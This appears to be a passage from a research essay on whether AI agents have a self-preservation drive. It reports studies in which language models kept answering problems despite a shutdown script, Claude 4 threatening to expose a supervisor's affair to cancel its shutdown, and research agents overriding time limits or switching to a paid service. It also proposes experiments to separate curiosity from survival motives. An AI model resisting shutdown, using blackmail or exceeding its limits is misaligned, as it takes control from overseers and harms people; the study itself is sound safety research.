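
| Claim | What would support it | What the game agents show |
|---|---|---|
| Survival behavior emerges | Rarer or later deaths than in comparable agents, without a reward for survival | Some support from scores, distances and videos |
| The agent represents its own survival | An internal signal that tracks whether the agent will continue, guides its choices and works for unfamiliar dangers | Nothing that requires it, because low value estimates near known dangers would be enough |
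| The agent would resist a switch-off | An agent with access to its off switch acts to stop it from working | Nothing, because no button in the game affects the training software |

Researchers could look for a representation of survival by training a small classifier to predict death a few steps ahead from the activity inside the policy network. Success would show that the network encodes information about danger, but not that it represents the agent's own continuation, since a learned association between certain jumps and bad outcomes would give the same predictions. The evidence would be more convincing if the same signal also rose near a new kind of hazard, and if changing the signal changed the agent's behavior. The fear network of Lipton and colleagues predicts death explicitly, but its designers built it to do so.

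Language models can at least describe their own shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model had to choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The experiment tested whether changing the model's internal activity would shift its answers toward STOP without affecting other tasks. The paper treats KEEP as a response that resembles self-preservation but does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention.

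Tests with language models also provide the direct evidence on resistance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of math problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem, and partway through they learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others cut its rate to 2 percent.

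Researchers at Google DeepMind then made the instructions even clearer. They told three leading models how to shut themselves down (by continuing to request the next problem), and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. An agent that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing that. These results suggest that the models had resisted because they were trying to finish the task and had not understood that the researchers wanted them to stop.

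A test by Lynch and colleagues, by contrast, gives some evidence of a drive for self-preservation. Claude 4, an Anthropic model, read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this study, which tested 16 models, and one other study, and rates their evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. One problem is that the models sometimes reasoned about what was good for the organization, not for themselves. Another is that the scenario left harmful action as the only way to preserve the model's goal. The review concludes that such tests cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions to how researchers set up the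 scenario.

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, takes these findings as evidence of instrumental self-preservation, but not of a survival instinct. Chin attributes the behavior to pursuing a goal with tools and an awareness of the situation. The replacement result fits this account if the goal was to finish the math problems.

The research-agent incidents are evidence about how an agent treats limits while completing a task. Nobody told The AI Scientist to shut down, and a longer time limit would have extended an experiment, not the model's existence. The Codex session that switched to a paid service also kept a job going. An agent could override such limits without representing its own survival, and one that valued its survival could still respect every time limit if it expected the harness to call it again.

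In the incidents, as in the math test, stopping would have left a task unfinished. To find out how much this matters, researchers could shut down some agents in the middle of a task and others after they had finished it. The unfinished task would explain the resistance if only the interrupted agents resisted, but not if both groups resisted equally.

### Experiments on motive

In games, researchers could test an agent's motive by changing what it loses when an episode ends while keeping everything else the same. All the following experiments would withhold the end-of-episode signal so that survival bias could not affect the results.

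Suppose the frontier gives a reward of 1 per step, and each death restarts the agent in an area it has never seen, worth 1.2 per step for the first 100 steps and 1 after that. With γ = 0.99, dying raises the agent's discounted return by about 13, whereas the ordinary reset in the long corridor lowered it by 57. An agent that seeks novelty should start dying on purpose. The researchers would need to measure deaths both immediately after the change and after further training, because the early results would mostly reflect habits from the old game. If the agent still avoided death after long training, something other than novelty would have to explain it.

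*Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) describes a setting that comes close to this. The method divides the screen of an Atari game into a grid and rewards the agent for each location it has not yet visited. When the agent loses its last life, the software clears the record of visited locations, so the agent earns rewards even at the familiar start of the next game. The purpose is to encourage exploration within each game, not to study death. To study death with this method, researchers would have to compare death rates with and without clearing the record.

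To make death effectively permanent, the software could show an unchanging game-over screen for 2,000 steps after each death while the algorithm kept counting rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 2,000 steps away keeps about two billionths of its value, so the agent would learn as if the screen lasted forever. The screen would soon become predictable and give no reward. At the frontier, the loss from dying would rise from 57 to 100, so the agent should become more careful.

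A dead end with nothing left to discover is a sharper test of whether an agent has a drive for self-preservation. In the earlier example, where death was not permanent, staying at a dead end was worth about 5 and dying about 8. If death is permanent, staying is still worth about 5, but dying is worth almost nothing. An agent that seeks novelty should therefore choose to die in the first case and stay in the second, while an agent that values survival in itself should stay in both.

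**A switch-off without loss of novelty.** The researchers could put a switch on the floor that pauses the game, saves it and resumes it at the same point. A clock on the screen would show the elapsed time, so the agent could detect the pause. The algorithm would count no steps during the pause. Avoiding the switch would take a detour of five familiar steps, each with a reward of 0.1. If the frontier lies just beyond the switch, the detour would reduce the agent's discounted reward by about 4.4 with γ = 0.99, so an agent that seeks novelty should walk over the switch.

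Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that applies here. Under six assumptions, an agent that can influence its own shutdown button will prevent someone from pressing it if the agent prefers the outcome of staying on, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome of shutdown. An agent that expects the same reward in both cases has no reason to interfere with the button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after the button is pressed or left alone, not about handling the button. A curious agent violates this at first because an unfamiliar switch surprises it, so the researchers would have to let it get used to the switch and the clock before the test.

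| Experiment | If the agent seeks novelty | If the agent values staying on |
|---|---|---|
| Restart in a new place | Dies more often after further training | Goes on avoiding death |
| Permanent death at a dead end | Stays, though it used to restart | Stays in both versions |
| Pause that costs no novelty | Walks over the switch | Takes the detour |

For purely curious agents, the left-hand predictions are close to certain after enough training, because curiosity is all they are trained to pursue. The first few encounters would be more informative, since they would show whether avoidance learned from enemies and pits extends to something that merely stops the agent.

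The result of the pause test would be harder to predict for language-model agents, because their training may have given them goals that nobody specified. Researchers could tell one group of agents that the harness will save their work and restart them an hour later, a second group that a different model will finish the task, and a third that nobody will. An agent that cares only about the task should accept the first two arrangements and might resist the third. One that cares about its own continuation should object to being replaced, even though the task would still get done.
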